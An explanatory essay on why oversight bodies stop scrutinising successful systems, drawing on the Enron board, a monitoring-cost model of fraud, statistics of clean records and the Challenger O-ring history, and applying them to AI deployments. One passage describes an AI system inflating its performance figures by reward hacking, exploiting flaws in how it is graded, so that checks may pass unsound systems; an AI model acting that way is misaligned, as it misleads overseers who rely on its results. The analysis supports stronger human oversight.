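# Why boards and regulators stop scrutinising successful AI systems, and what could keep them asking questions

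## Boards, regulators and the example of Enron

Two groups oversee a company's managers: the board of directors, which shareholders elect, and regulators, the public authorities that hold companies to the law. Both must now check AI systems too. People have long complained that boards and regulators question struggling businesses closely but leave very successful ones alone. AI strengthens that complaint because a system can produce excellent results by methods that nobody in the company has examined.

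### Boards, committees and regulators

The collapse of the energy company Enron is among the best-documented cases of a board that did not ask questions. *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002), a report by the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, lists the duties of a typical American board: reviewing the company's strategy, choosing and paying its senior executives, evaluating the outside auditor, overseeing the financial statements and monitoring performance. Many directors are non-executive, meaning that they do not work in the company's management. Because a full board meets only a few times a year, it hands detailed work to committees of a few directors each, who report back. Enron's board had five committees, including a finance committee that approved deals of $75 million or more and an audit committee that approved the accounts and dealt with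 the auditor.

A regulator is outside the company and gets its powers from statute, which may let it license the company, inspect it, demand its records, fine it or order it to stop. Because it watches a whole industry, it has less time for any single firm. The term "oversight body" covers any board, board committee or regulator with authority to question, change or stop what managers do.

Boards and regulators see a company largely through its managers. In Corporate Board Member's *What Directors Think 2026* (2026), 53% of directors reported that they do not often receive real-time data between meetings. At Enron, committee chairmen settled agendas by telephone with managers, who then supplied the briefing papers and gave most of the presentations. Directors had routine contact with fewer than a dozen senior officers and did not routinely meet without managers present. Regulators can compel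 documents, but they too must first know which ones to ask for, and most of the people who know work for the company.

### Who oversees AI deployments now

An AI deployment is an AI system in real use, including use inside the company that built it. In large companies, the audit committee usually oversees AI deployments, according to *AI Governance* (Morrison, 2026), a summary of survey work by the business research group The Conference Board. Some of this work has moved to technology committees since 2023. *Questions for Boards on Emerging Technologies* (2026) reports that 17% of boards in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, have a technology committee, up from 10% in 2018. Nearly half of the boards of the hundred largest US companies have assigned AI oversight to a specific committee, according to JD Supra's *Recent Developments for Directors* (2026).

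Most smaller companies disclose nothing about how their boards oversee AI. Morrison's *Emerging Proxy Disclosure Practices & Expectations* (2026) cites a review by ISS, a firm that advises investors on how to vote their shares. The review covered the shareholder documents of more than 3,000 US companies and found 245 that disclosed any board-level oversight of AI. Some of the others presumably have such oversight but don't disclose it.

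No single regulator is in charge of AI in the United States. According to The Pomerantz Monitor's *The Impact of AI on Corporate Risk Reporting* (2026), the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices what listed companies tell investors, has adopted no disclosure rules specific to AI. In the survey that Morrison summarises, companies most often align their AI governance with a voluntary framework from the US standards agency NIST (70%), followed by the European Union's AI Act, which is law (53%).

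The Conference Board (2026) found that the share of S&P 500 companies disclosing AI as a risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 83% in 2025. The 83% is widely misreported as the share of boards that name AI a material risk, alongside the figure that 2.7% of directors disclose AI expertise. Company disclosures are weak evidence that any director has asked about AI. The earlier edition (The Conference Board, 2025) counted disclosures in annual filings with the securities regulator, where lawyers draft the risk sections. National Law Review's *What Corporate America Fears About AI* (2025) calls that drafting "inherently defensive".

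Disclosed AI expertise among S&P 500 directors rose from 1.5% in 2021 to 2.7% in 2025. Morgan Stanley's *How Boards and Executives Are Governing the Rise of AI* (2026), using ISS data from June 2026, finds that around one-fifth of non-executive directors at S&P 500 companies have AI skills, and that 68% of the companies have at least one such director. The two datasets are only six months apart, so the sevenfold gap must come mostly from what each counts as expertise. Most of Morgan Stanley's skilled directors (62%) joined their boards in 2022 or earlier, so they are unlikely to have run a company while it was adopting AI. Of the 130 executives The Conference Board surveyed, 23% called their board highly fluent in AI, and 25% said it had little or no fluency.

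### Scrutiny and its lapse

Expertise would not be enough anyway, because a director can understand a subject well and never look into it. Scrutiny means seeking evidence that managers did not select and having the power to act on it. Suppose managers present a board with rising satisfaction scores for an AI customer-service system. Directors who discuss the scores, however sharply, are still relying on evidence the managers chose. They begin to scrutinise the system when they have someone pull a random sample of conversations, or speak to the staff who handle complaints, and can suspend the system if they dislike what they find.

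This standard is stricter than much current advice. Henderson and Smith, in *How Boards Can Lead in a World Remade by AI*, a memorandum from the accounting firm EY, worry that directors may not understand how their company uses AI. They recommend that management maintain a summary for the board and that directors get regular updates from different parts of the business. That would inform directors, but the evidence would still reach them through managers. Henderson and Smith also recommend third-party tests for unintended behaviour, which is closer to scrutiny, but they make management responsible for arranging the tests.

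A lapse of scrutiny occurs when an oversight body has the authority and the occasion to probe but does not. The occasion may be a scheduled review, a request for approval, or a red flag, which is information that should prompt a reasonable overseer to ask further questions. Several other conditions look similar. An overseer whom managers have kept truly uninformed had no occasion to probe. An incompetent overseer may probe but fail to understand the answer, and a corrupt one keeps quiet because it benefits from doing so.

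Justified trust is harder to distinguish from a lapse in scrutiny, because in both cases the overseer is not asking questions. An overseer who has recently seen independent evidence that a system works, and has no new reason to doubt it, can reasonably leave it alone for a while. Under the definition of a lapse, a board that never checks a system has lapsed whether or not the system is sound.

### What Enron's directors knew and did

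Enron began with pipelines and power plants, moved into online energy trading, and was the seventh-largest listed company in the United States when it filed for bankruptcy on December 2, 2001. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations interviewed 13 past and present directors and gathered over a million pages of documents. It found that the board had considerable expertise in accounting and complex finance. Robert Jaedicke, who chaired the audit committee, was a former accounting professor and dean of Stanford's business school. The board's votes were nearly always unanimous, and directors could recall only two occasions in many years when anyone had dissented.

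On February 7, 1999, partners of Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, gave the audit committee a one-page sheet that graded the risk of the company's accounting practices. Every issue on it had at least one "H", for high. One partner, David Duncan, wrote in his notes that many of the practices "push limits", and a lawyer for a second partner wrote in 2002 that the auditors had described some areas as "at the edge". Jaedicke testified that he did not recall hearing "push limits" and that the auditors usually expressed comfort. By 2002 both sides had reason to remember the meeting in their own favour, but the sheet is a written record from the meeting itself. No committee member objected, asked for a second opinion or called for more caution. Andersen gave similar briefings once or twice a year until 2001. The full board normally heard about such presentations from the committee's chairman.

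In June 1999 the board had a clearer reason to ask questions. It allowed the chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, to set up and run LJM1, a private investment partnership that would do business with Enron. Fastow would have an interest on both sides of those deals, which Enron's code of conduct forbade without a waiver. The directors approved the arrangement in a one-hour telephone meeting that also dealt with a stock split, a new corporate jet and a power plant in the Middle East. In October they approved a second partnership, LJM2.

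In May 2000 managers told Enron's finance committee that LJM2 had brought the company more than $2 billion in "funds flow", roughly cash coming in, during its first six months. The company secretary noted at the same meeting that Fastow was spending three hours a week on LJM. One director, Norman Blake, later told investigators that he had taken special note of the $2 billion, but neither he nor anyone else asked how so little work could produce so much money. The board also learned that Enron's gross revenue had risen from $40 billion in 1999 to $100 billion in 2000. The Subcommittee wrote that these figures were "striking, yet apparently no Board member questioned them". Minutes can omit questions, but directors defending their conduct had good reason to remember any they had asked, and the Subcommittee could not substantiate their claim to have asked tough ones.

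The board did set up controls on the partnerships, and it is in the way directors used them that the lapse is easiest to see:

- For its first annual review of LJM's dealings, the audit committee received a single sheet naming eight transactions, each described in ten words or fewer. Members spent 15 to 30 minutes on it with Enron's chief accounting officer. They never asked for the approval forms behind the deals, which typically ran to a few pages.
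- Managers gave the finance committee a projected return for LJM2 of about 18%. LJM's report to its own investors, five months later, claimed 69%. No director asked to see that report.
- In October 2000 the finance committee wanted to know what Fastow was earning from LJM. Charles LeMaistre, who chaired the compensation committee, twice asked Enron's pay officer for the outside income of all top executives. He avoided naming Fastow, for fear of gossip, and let the matter drop when no answer came.

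A year later, after a newspaper article on the partnerships, LeMaistre and a colleague called Fastow and asked how much he had made from them. Fastow admitted to $45 million. LeMaistre wrote "incredible" in the margin of his notes, and the next day the board put Fastow on leave. The directors had always had the authority to ask and to act. But asking a manager is only the start of scrutiny, as the same call shows. Fastow gave a false answer when LeMaistre asked which other employees had profited.

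### The directors' defence

All 13 directors denied that they had failed. They told the Subcommittee that they had relied on assurances from managers, Andersen and the company's outside lawyers, and that nobody could blame them for what those people had hidden. This was partly true. Andersen's partners never told the board that 14 of them had met in February 2001 to decide whether to keep Enron as a client, and the directors did not see an employee's letter warning the chairman, Kenneth Lay, that Enron might "implode" in accounting scandals. The Subcommittee accepted that directors had sometimes been misled, but replied that they already knew of the conflict of interest, the risky accounting and the sums involved, and should therefore have demanded more. Concealment is a much weaker excuse for a director who did not ask than for one who asked and got a false answer.

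Ignorance therefore explains only part of the board's conduct. Incompetence explains little of it, although some directors later said they had only a limited understanding of the most complex deals. Many directors also had financial ties to Enron beyond their generous pay. The Subcommittee concluded that these ties compromised the board's independence, which is a lesser charge than corruption.

The directors' best defence is that their trust was justified. Andersen approved Enron's accounts every year, and an outside auditor's opinion can entitle a board to relax its scrutiny. But Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for consulting, and Andersen had helped to design the transactions it was auditing. Most directors had not worried about how close Andersen was to Enron, though one, Lord Wakeham, said that he had. Directors who trusted Andersen's approval also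 had the same reason to take it seriously when it rated Enron's accounting practices "H", for high risk.

So Enron fits the definition of a lapse, but it is less certain that success caused it. In April 2001 managers told directors that 64% of the company's investment portfolio was "troubled" or performing below expectations. That October the board heard about an $800 million charge against earnings and an anonymous employee's warning, yet the directors interviewed said they left the meeting thinking the company was still on track. The board stayed quiet even after the news turned bad. Trust built up during the good years may have kept the directors from asking questions, or they may never have asked many. The Subcommittee set out to judge their conduct and did not try to determine which explanation was right.

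### The successes nobody investigates

Investigators write post-mortems only on failures, so they can find out how often failed companies had unquestioning boards. To find out how often companies with such boards fail, they would also need to study the ones that survived.

Suppose 1,000 companies report outstanding results. The boards of 900 ask no questions, the boards of the other 100 probe, and 1% of the companies in each group later collapse. Investigators who study the ten collapses will correctly find that nine of the boards had asked no questions. That finding will look damning, even though the boards' silence made no difference to the risk in this example.

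Looking at more fraud cases does not solve this problem. The Subcommittee cites a 1999 study of 200 companies involved in financial-statement fraud, whose boards appeared to be dominated by insiders and whose audit committees were weak and rarely met. Because all 200 were fraud cases, the pattern doesn't show how many honest companies had the same kind of board. Enron also doesn't fit the pattern, since its audit committee met regularly and included trained accountants.

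Hindsight also adds bias. The Subcommittee already knew that Enron had collapsed when it picked the dozen or more red flags in its chart out of three years of board papers. A post-mortem can still establish what directors knew, when they knew it and what they did next, and Enron's does so in rare detail. To measure the danger of not asking questions, researchers would also need to study companies with equally good results whose boards did probe, and companies whose unexamined success turned out to be sound. Comparable records don't exist for those companies because nobody opens inquiries into them.

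## When checking a successful system no longer seems worth the cost

Post-mortems cannot settle whether success makes overseers stop asking questions, but economists have worked out when a sensible overseer would stop. In *Booms, Busts, and Fraud* (2007), Povel, Singh and Winton built a model in which rational investors leave the most promising firms unchecked, so the result does not depend on laziness, flattery or bias.

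### The two thresholds

In the model, investors decide whether to fund a firm's project. The project is either sound or unsound, and the firm's manager knows which. Four quantities settle what the investors should do:

- *p*, their confidence, meaning the probability that the project is sound, given everything they have seen so far
- *G*, the average gain from funding a sound project
- *L*, the average loss from funding an unsound one
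- *c*, the monitoring cost, meaning the money, time and goodwill they must spend to learn the project's true state

Investors who refuse the project gain nothing. If they pay for a check and then fund the project only if it is sound, they make *pG* − *c* on average. If they fund it without checking, they make *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*.

Checking is better than refusing when *pG* is greater than *c*, so confidence *p* must be above *c*/*G*. Checking is better than funding without a check when the expected loss it would avert, (1 − *p*)*L*, is greater than *c*, so *p* must be below 1 − *c*/*L*. A check is therefore worthwhile only when confidence is between these two thresholds. Below the lower one, the project is too unlikely to be sound to justify a check, and above the upper one, a check is too unlikely to find a problem.

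Suppose the gain is 100, the loss is 400 and a check costs 10. Checking is then worthwhile when confidence is between 10% and 97.5%. At 95% confidence, a check averts an expected loss of 20, but at 99% it averts only 4, which is less than it costs. If a check cost more than 80, the lower threshold would exceed the upper one, and checking would not be worthwhile at any level of confidence.

Povel and colleagues modelled how investors choose which firms to fund, but they point out that the model also fits a large shareholder deciding whether to leave a manager in charge. A board is in much the same position.

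The rule does not excuse Enron's directors. Reading the LJM approval forms would have taken them almost no effort, which puts the upper threshold close to 100%, and after their auditors' warnings they had no grounds for being that sure. LeMaistre's reluctance to name Fastow suggests that checking would have lost them goodwill, and the prospect of that can stop even a check that takes ten minutes.

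### Losses that fall on outsiders

The loss in the rule is the loss to whoever decides whether to check. If a failure would still cost 400 in total, but the company would bear only 100 and customers or the public the other 300, the board's upper threshold falls from 97.5% to 90%.

At 93% confidence, a check would save the company an expected 7, which is less than the 10 it costs, so the board stops checking. The same check would avert an expected loss of 28 if everyone's losses were counted. A board that served its shareholders faithfully and made no mistakes would therefore stop checking while the risk to the public still justified a check. If the company's share of the loss were 11 or less, no level of confidence would make a check worthwhile to the board.

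Fines and lawsuits narrow the gap by making the company bear more of the harm, although a company cannot lose more than it owns. Cheaper checks also narrow it. If a check cost 2 instead of 10, the board would stop at 98% and the public would want it to stop at 99.5%. Regulators exist partly to act for the outsiders, but they have their own incentives to scrutinise less when things are going well.

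### Why deception peaks in good times

Povel and colleagues also let managers influence investors' confidence, which has so far been taken as given. Every manager wants funding, even for an unsound project, because running a funded firm brings personal benefits. Before deciding whether to check, investors see a free report on the firm, either good or bad. The report is usually good if the project is sound and bad if it is not. But the manager of an unsound project can make a good report more likely by misstating the results, which takes some effort and carries some risk of punishment. Investors who check will still find that the project is unsound.

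Managers gain from misstating only if a good report would win funding without a check and a bad report might not. That depends on how confident investors were before seeing any report. Povel and colleagues distinguish five regimes. The confidence levels in the table come from putting illustrative numbers into their formulas. The gain, loss and cost are the same as before. Good reports come from 80% of sound projects, 20% of unsound projects with honest managers, and 50% of unsound projects whose managers misstate.

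| Regime | Confidence before the report | Investors | Managers of unsound projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-Trust | Below 90.7% | Fund nothing without a check | Report honestly |
| Skeptical | 90.7% to 96.1% | Check some firms with good reports, and check or refuse all those with bad ones | Sometimes misstate |
| Trust-Signals | 96.1% to 99.0% | Fund every firm with a good report unchecked, and check or refuse the rest | Always misstate |
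| Optimistic | 99.0% to 99.4% | Fund every firm with a good report unchecked, and check some of the rest | Sometimes misstate |
| Fund-Everything | Above 99.4% | Fund every firm unchecked | Report honestly |

Deception is most common near the upper threshold, where investors are almost indifferent about checking and the report can decide whether they do. It disappears in the very best times because investors attribute a bad report to bad luck and fund the firm anyway, so managers have no need to lie. Povel and colleagues see this pattern in the late 1990s. Investors eagerly funded internet firms with untested business plans, and few of those firms faced accusations of fraud. Investors liked telecoms firms too, but read their accounts more carefully, and the accounts of WorldCom, Qwest, Global Crossing and others turned out to be misleading.

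Cheaper checks can make misstatement more common when investors are already very confident. Suppose the cost of a check falls from 10 to 4. If investors are 97% confident, the share of managers with unsound projects who misstate falls from all of them to about a fifth, because investors begin to check some of the good reports. If investors are 99.2% confident, the share rises from about 55% to all of them. These investors still do not check good reports, but they now check every bad one instead of only some, so managers have more reason to avoid producing a bad report.

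Fuller disclosure can backfire in a similar way. Suppose investors are 95% confident, checks again cost 10, and better accounting rules halve the share of honestly reported unsound projects that look good, from 20% to 10%. Investors then trust good reports more, so managers gain more by misstating, and the share who do it rises from 63% to 97%. The share of unsound projects that produce good reports stays at 39%. Povel and colleagues conclude that disclosure rules reduce fraud only if they make misstating harder.

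### Why deception surfaces in the bust

Managers and investors act on how good they think times are, and their beliefs lag behind changes in the actual share of sound projects. Suppose everyone believes that 97% of projects are sound, when the true figure has fallen to 80%. Out of 1,000 projects, investors expect 30 to be unsound and 15 of those to win funding with good reports. In fact 200 are unsound. The managers of all 200 misreport, because they also think good reports will go unchecked, and about 100 of them get funding.

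Investors discover this when the losses arrive. Misstatement also delays the discovery by making the reports less informative when investors most need them. In the model, the investors made the best decisions they could with what they knew, although commentators usually blame such episodes on careless investors. Povel and colleagues do accept that real waves of over-optimism would make matters worse.

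### The test on share offerings

In *Corporate fraud and business conditions* (2010), Winton, Tracy Wang and Xiaoyun Yu tested the model on companies selling shares to the public for the first time. Their sample consisted of US firms that filed for such offerings between 1995 and 2005, according to the Carlson School of Management's *The Relationship Between Corporate Fraud and Investor Optimism* (2013). Firms were more likely to commit fraud when investors were optimistic about their industry, but the probability fell again when optimism was extreme, as the model predicts.

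An earlier version, *Corporate Fraud and Business Conditions* (Wang, Winton and Yu, 2008), covered firms that went public between 1995 and 2002. It found that firms backed by venture capitalists were less likely to commit fraud when investors thought poorly of the industry, but more likely when investors thought well of it. Underwriters, the banks that sell the shares, seemed more concerned with preventing fraud itself. Wang and colleagues suggest that venture capitalists check in order to find good investments, while underwriters have their reputations to protect. If that is right, how much an overseer checks in good times depends on what it stands to lose.

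The hump shape is stronger evidence for the model than a simple rise in fraud during booms, which many theories would predict. But the test is not fully independent, because Winton helped to build the model and the sample includes the internet and telecoms boom, which had already been used to illustrate it. The researchers also found that short-term executive pay, which varies with optimism too, contributes to the pattern, so reduced checking explains only part of it. A related paper, *Industry informational interactions and corporate fraud*, supports that part of the explanation. It found that fraud is more common in industries whose structure leads people to gather less information about individual firms.

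A harder problem is that researchers can count only the frauds that somebody discovers. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) used the collapse of Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, to estimate how many go undiscovered. Andersen had audited about a fifth of large listed US firms, and after Enron, new auditors, journalists and short-sellers were intensely suspicious of its former clients. Dyck and colleagues compared the misconduct discovered at those firms with the misconduct discovered elsewhere, and estimated that only about a third of corporate frauds surface in normal times. On that basis, about 10% of large listed firms (range 7% to 14%) commit securities fraud in an average year.

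Most of their measures of detected misconduct also peak around 2000, which they read as consistent with the share-offering study. But people were unusually suspicious in the years that followed. If people look harder after a crash, they will uncover frauds from the boom that would have stayed hidden in a quieter decade, and the boom will look more fraudulent than it was. *The Quality of Financial Reporting Around Initial Public Offerings* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) describes a study of later corrections to pre-offering accounts, which contradicts the view that misreporting is pervasive among firms going public. Even if fraud is uncommon, it can still increase when investors are confident.

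### What changes when the firm is an AI deployment

The evidence concerns companies raising money from investors, so applying the model to an AI deployment is an analogy. The board or regulator stands in for the investors, the deployment for the project, and the performance figures that managers present for the free report.

The two-threshold rule transfers best to AI, because it depends only on confidence, gains, losses and costs. The five regimes assume a manager who knows the truth and chooses whether to misstate it, but the managers of an AI deployment may not know whether it is sound. An AI system can also score well by exploiting flaws in how it is graded instead of doing the task as intended (reward hacking), without any manager deciding to deceive anyone. In such cases, the model's one reassuring result, that deception fades in the very best times, no longer holds, because it depends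 on managers who stop lying when they have no need to.

One check is enough in the model because a project never changes, but an AI deployment changes when engineers update the system or people start using it for new tasks. Suppose a check shows that a system is sound, and the system then has a 1% chance each month of becoming unsound. If the board learns nothing else, its confidence that the system is sound falls below 97.5% after three months, and under the rule it should check again. A board that bears only a quarter of the loss, and so checks only when its confidence falls below 90%, would wait eleven months.

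Checks in the model are also perfect, though Povel and colleagues say they need only be more accurate than the free report and harder to distort. But a weak check is worth less. If it catches only half of unsound systems, it averts half the loss, and the upper threshold in the original example drops from 97.5% to 95%. It is therefore rational for an overseer with poor tools to stop checking sooner, even though it is missing more faults. A check is worth nothing if whatever inflates the performance figures also lets unsound systems pass the check.

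A board may also be more confident than the evidence justifies. Investors in the model may be unlucky, but they draw the right conclusions from what they see. A board that is 98% sure of its AI system, when the evidence supports only 90%, will skip a check that costs 10 and would have averted an expected loss of 40. How much a clean record should raise a board's confidence is a separate question.

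The least realistic assumption for many AI deployments is that overseers bear the loss. When a bank's AI system wrongly rejects a creditworthy borrower, the borrower may lose a house, while the bank loses some interest. The bank might never find out about the mistake, since nobody observes whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

### Is less checking simply efficient?

All this could be defended as good management. Spending 10 to avert an expected loss of 4 is wasteful, and it leaves the people who do the checking less time for more serious problems. Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend (2021) studied how Federal Reserve bank supervisors spend their time. They estimate that when supervisors shifted hours towards larger banks after 2008, risk rose on average across all banks. Even an ideal overseer would let some deception through. *Everlasting Fraud* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2021) models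 an overseer who matches detection effort to the severity of fraud, and in that model fraud never dies out.

Overseers may still check successful institutions too little, even though the objection is right that nobody should check everything all the time. The best evidence comes from banks. US law requires regulators to examine most banks at least every 12 months, but allows up to 18 months for healthy banks below a certain size. Rezende and Wu (2013), in *The Effects of Supervision on Bank Performance*, compared banks on either side of this size limit, which Congress and regulators have moved several times. The limit matters only for banks that regulators already rate well, which an efficient supervisor might leave alone. Shortening the gap between examinations by 100 days raised return on equity by 1.68 percentage points, against an average of about 12%. It also cut bad loans by an amount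 equal to 0.64% of all lending, against an average of about 1%.

Those effects are surprisingly large, and they come from small banks. Emmons (2012), in *Discussion of "The Effects of Supervision on Bank Performance"*, objected that the study offered no generalizable evidence about large US banks or about other countries. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, a separate study, fills part of that gap by comparing banks that rank among the largest in their district, and get extra supervisory attention as a result, with similar banks that do not rank among the largest. The closely supervised banks took less risk and did not grow more slowly or earn less. Neither result transfers directly to AI, but both count against the idea that scrutiny of a healthy institution mostly hurts its performance.

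The model also exposes a flaw in the efficiency argument. Its investors decide whether to check after they have seen the report, when it is too late to influence what the manager wrote, so they ignore the deterrent value of checking. Suppose there are 1,000 projects at 97% confidence, and misstating costs a manager half of the expected gain from it. Investors who never check good reports fund 15 unsound projects and lose 6,000, and they spend another 2,090 checking the bad reports. If they committed in advance to checking just over half of the good reports, managers would no longer gain by misstating. Investors would then spend about 6,100 on checks and lose about 1,200 on unsound projects, for a total of roughly 7,300 instead of 8,090.

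The commitment is hard to keep. Once managers have stopped misstating, each check of a good report costs 10 and averts an expected loss of about 3, so on any given day skipping the check seems sensible.

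## What a run of good results proves and what it leaves open

A board that follows the two-threshold rule stops checking once it is confident enough that a system is sound. That confidence usually comes from a long record without failures. Such a record is evidence of soundness, but the risks it leaves open are larger than they may seem. Experiments also show that people give decision makers credit for good luck.

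### The rule of three

Suppose a company has run an AI system for 200 weeks without a serious failure. Assume for now that every week carries the same unknown risk of failure, *r*, and that one week has no effect on the next. The chance of a clean week is 1 − *r*, and the chance of *n* clean weeks in a row is (1 − *r*)ⁿ.

If a system's failure rate *r* were high, a long run of *n* trials without a failure would be very unlikely. Statisticians working at 95% confidence reject any value of *r* that would produce such a run less than 5% of the time, so the highest value they cannot reject satisfies (1 − *r*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *r*) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. When *r* is small, ln(1 − *r*) is close to −*r*, so *r* is about 3/*n*. This result is called the rule of three. After *n* trials without a failure, a failure rate as high as about 3/*n* cannot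 be ruled out at 95% confidence. The approximation is good once *n* is above 30.

For 200 clean weeks, the limit is 3/200, or 1.5% a week. At that rate, the chance of at least one failure in the next 52 weeks is 1 − 0.985⁵², or about 54%. Nearly four years of clean results are therefore compatible with a system that will probably fail within the next year. To rule out a yearly risk of more than 10%, the company would need about 1,480 clean weeks, or over 28 years.

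The rule became known through medicine. The note *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* credits it to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. The note, addressed mainly to surgeons who claimed that none of their patients had died, advises checking how many operations a surgeon has done before drawing any conclusion from a record of no deaths.

### A limit is not a forecast

The 54% is the highest yearly risk consistent with the record, not the most likely one, and treating it as a forecast can lead a board to make bad decisions. Suppose the AI system replaced a team of people who made a serious mistake in 1% of weeks. A board that compares the team's observed 1% with the AI system's limit of 1.5% will bring the team back, although the AI system has not failed once. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* identifies this comparison of an observed rate with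 an upper limit as a weakness of the rule. It also warns that combining several limits compounds the pessimism. If ten AI systems all run for the same 200 weeks without a serious mistake, adding their limits gives about 15% a week for the group. But the group as a whole also has 200 weeks without a serious mistake, so its own limit is 1.5%.

A forecast requires a starting belief about the risk, which statisticians call a prior. Two standard priors are meant to express having no opinion, yet after the same 200 clean weeks the uniform prior gives a 21% chance of failure in the next year and the Jeffreys prior gives 11%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that because such priors conflict, people should use whatever they know about the risk. If similar systems elsewhere had four failures in 500 weeks, the board could start from a weekly risk of 0.8%, or 34% a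 year. Adding its own 200 clean weeks makes four failures in 700, which lowers the risk to about 26% a year, still too high to call the system safe.

The same reasoning shows when a clean record justifies less checking. Suppose a board is 90% confident that its system is sound, and an unsound system would fail visibly in 1.5% of weeks. Only about one unsound system in 20 would get through 200 weeks without a visible failure, so a clean record of that length raises the board's confidence to 99.5%, above the 97.5% at which checking stopped being worthwhile in the earlier example. But if an unsound system would fail visibly in only 0.1% of weeks, the same record raises confidence to 91.7%, and the board should keep checking. If the fault never shows up in the figures, confidence stays at 90% however long the run, and some faults make the figures look better.

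### When old weeks stop counting

All these calculations assume that the system, its work and its users stay the same.

If engineers replaced the underlying model 30 weeks ago, the new model has only 30 of the 200 clean weeks, and the limit rises from 1.5% to about 10% a week. That may be too strict, because an update often leaves much of a system unchanged. A board that thinks an old week is half as informative as a new one could count 115 weeks, which gives a limit of 2.6%. But it would need some evidence for that weighting, and the engineers who made the update are usually best placed to supply it.

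Wider use raises the risk of a failure even if the system stays the same. Suppose the system handled 1,000 customer conversations a week, and its record of 200,000 conversations puts the upper limit on its failure rate at 1.5 per 100,000. If the company expands to 10,000 conversations a week, the chance of a failure in any given week could be as high as 14%, compared with 1.5% before.

New users can weaken the evidence much more. Suppose only 2,000 of those 200,000 conversations, or 1%, were in Spanish. The upper limit on the failure rate for Spanish conversations is then 0.15%, which is 100 times the limit for all conversations. If the company enters a new market and 500 of its 1,000 weekly conversations are in Spanish, its clean record cannot rule out a failure in about half of all weeks.

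The record is also only as reliable as the company's ability to notice failures. If it notices half of them, the limit doubles to 3% a week, or about 79% over a year. And if all 200 weeks were alike, they don't amount to 200 separate tests. A lending system that has run only while the economy was growing hasn't been tested in a recession.

### Judging decisions by how they turned out

A board that understood all this could still give its managers too much credit for a clean record. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result even when the result adds nothing to what the judge already knew about it. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and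 add five years to his life expectancy, but that killed 8% of patients. The students gave the decision an average of 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died, although they had the same information about the risk each time. Of the eight students questioned afterwards, seven said that outcomes should not count, but those seven had shown the bias too.

The students may have thought the physician knew something they didn't, so Baron and Hershey ran another experiment with gambles, in which a fair roulette wheel settled every result. On a scale from −30 to 30, students gave 7.5 to a man who chose an 80% chance of $300 over a certain $200 and won, and −6.5 to a man who made the same choice and lost. Elsewhere in the study, subjects were more willing to let someone decide for them after a good outcome. A board does something similar when it gives a successful chief executive more discretion.

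Twenty students is a very small sample, but the result has held up. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case online with 692 people and fixed their main analyses in advance. Each person saw only one outcome, so nobody could remember and repeat an earlier rating. The gap between ratings after good and bad outcomes was 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, larger than in the original study. Among people who said that outcomes should not count, the gap was 0.64 standard deviations.

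Directors have a better reason to judge by results than the subjects in these experiments did. Baron and Hershey point out that results are a fair clue to the quality of a decision when the decision maker knew things the judge does not, especially if the decision maker has reason to deceive the judge. A board is often in that position with its managers. The experiments removed this reason by design, so they show that people rely on outcomes even without it, but not how much of a real board's reliance on good results is a mistake.

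### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but by chance did not. Most records list it as a success. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked a group of students and a group of NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Both groups rated the manager with the near miss much like the successful one, and differently from the one who failed.

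Dillon and Tinsley then found that participants who knew about a near miss chose riskier options than those who did not, because the situation felt safer to them. They felt this way even though they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. A lower estimate could have justified the riskier choices, since a system that survives a dangerous event may be sturdier than anyone thought.

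Near misses should usually make a board less reassured by a clean record. Suppose three events during the 200 clean weeks each had an even chance of ending in a serious failure. On average, three such events would cause one and a half failures, which suggests a weekly risk of about 0.75%, or 32% over a year. These figures are estimates, not worst cases.

How people describe a near miss to themselves seems to strongly affect the risks they take next. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, studied decisions about hurricane evacuation, Caribbean cruises in hurricane season and deep-water oil drilling. People took more risks after a near miss if they saw it as a disaster that did not occur, and more precautions if they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. The pattern held across groups with different levels of expertise.

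*Organizational Correctives for Improving Recognition of Near-Miss Events* analysed a database of anomaly reports from NASA's unmanned missions and found that staff reported more near misses when the organisation put more emphasis on safety and when a project had more at stake. More reports could mean more incidents, but in follow-up laboratory experiments the same two conditions made people better at telling a near miss from a success.

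### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board. Rubber rings called O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets, and hot gas had escaped through it. Engineers at the rockets' manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, had advised against launching below 53°F. Their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, and the temperature at lift-off was 36°F, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

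The sociologist Diane Vaughan found that managers in the Challenger case had largely followed the rules, although she had begun studying it because she expected to find that they had broken them. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) popularised her term "normalisation of deviance" for the way people in an organisation come to treat departures from their own standards as normal.

Hot gas had been eroding the shuttle's O-rings for years. After each flight, engineers examined the damage, worked out a cause, made a repair or adjustment and declared the shuttle safe to fly. Vaughan's *System Effects* gives three reasons why the evidence did not alarm them. Some of it was mixed, because a flight with damage would be followed by one with less or none, which suggested that the repair had worked. Some was weak, because the worst incidents happened in such unusual conditions that a repeat seemed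 unlikely. And some damage became so frequent that engineers took it as a sign that the shuttle was behaving as predicted. Every safe landing supported the belief that the damage was tolerable, and each review started from what the previous one had accepted.

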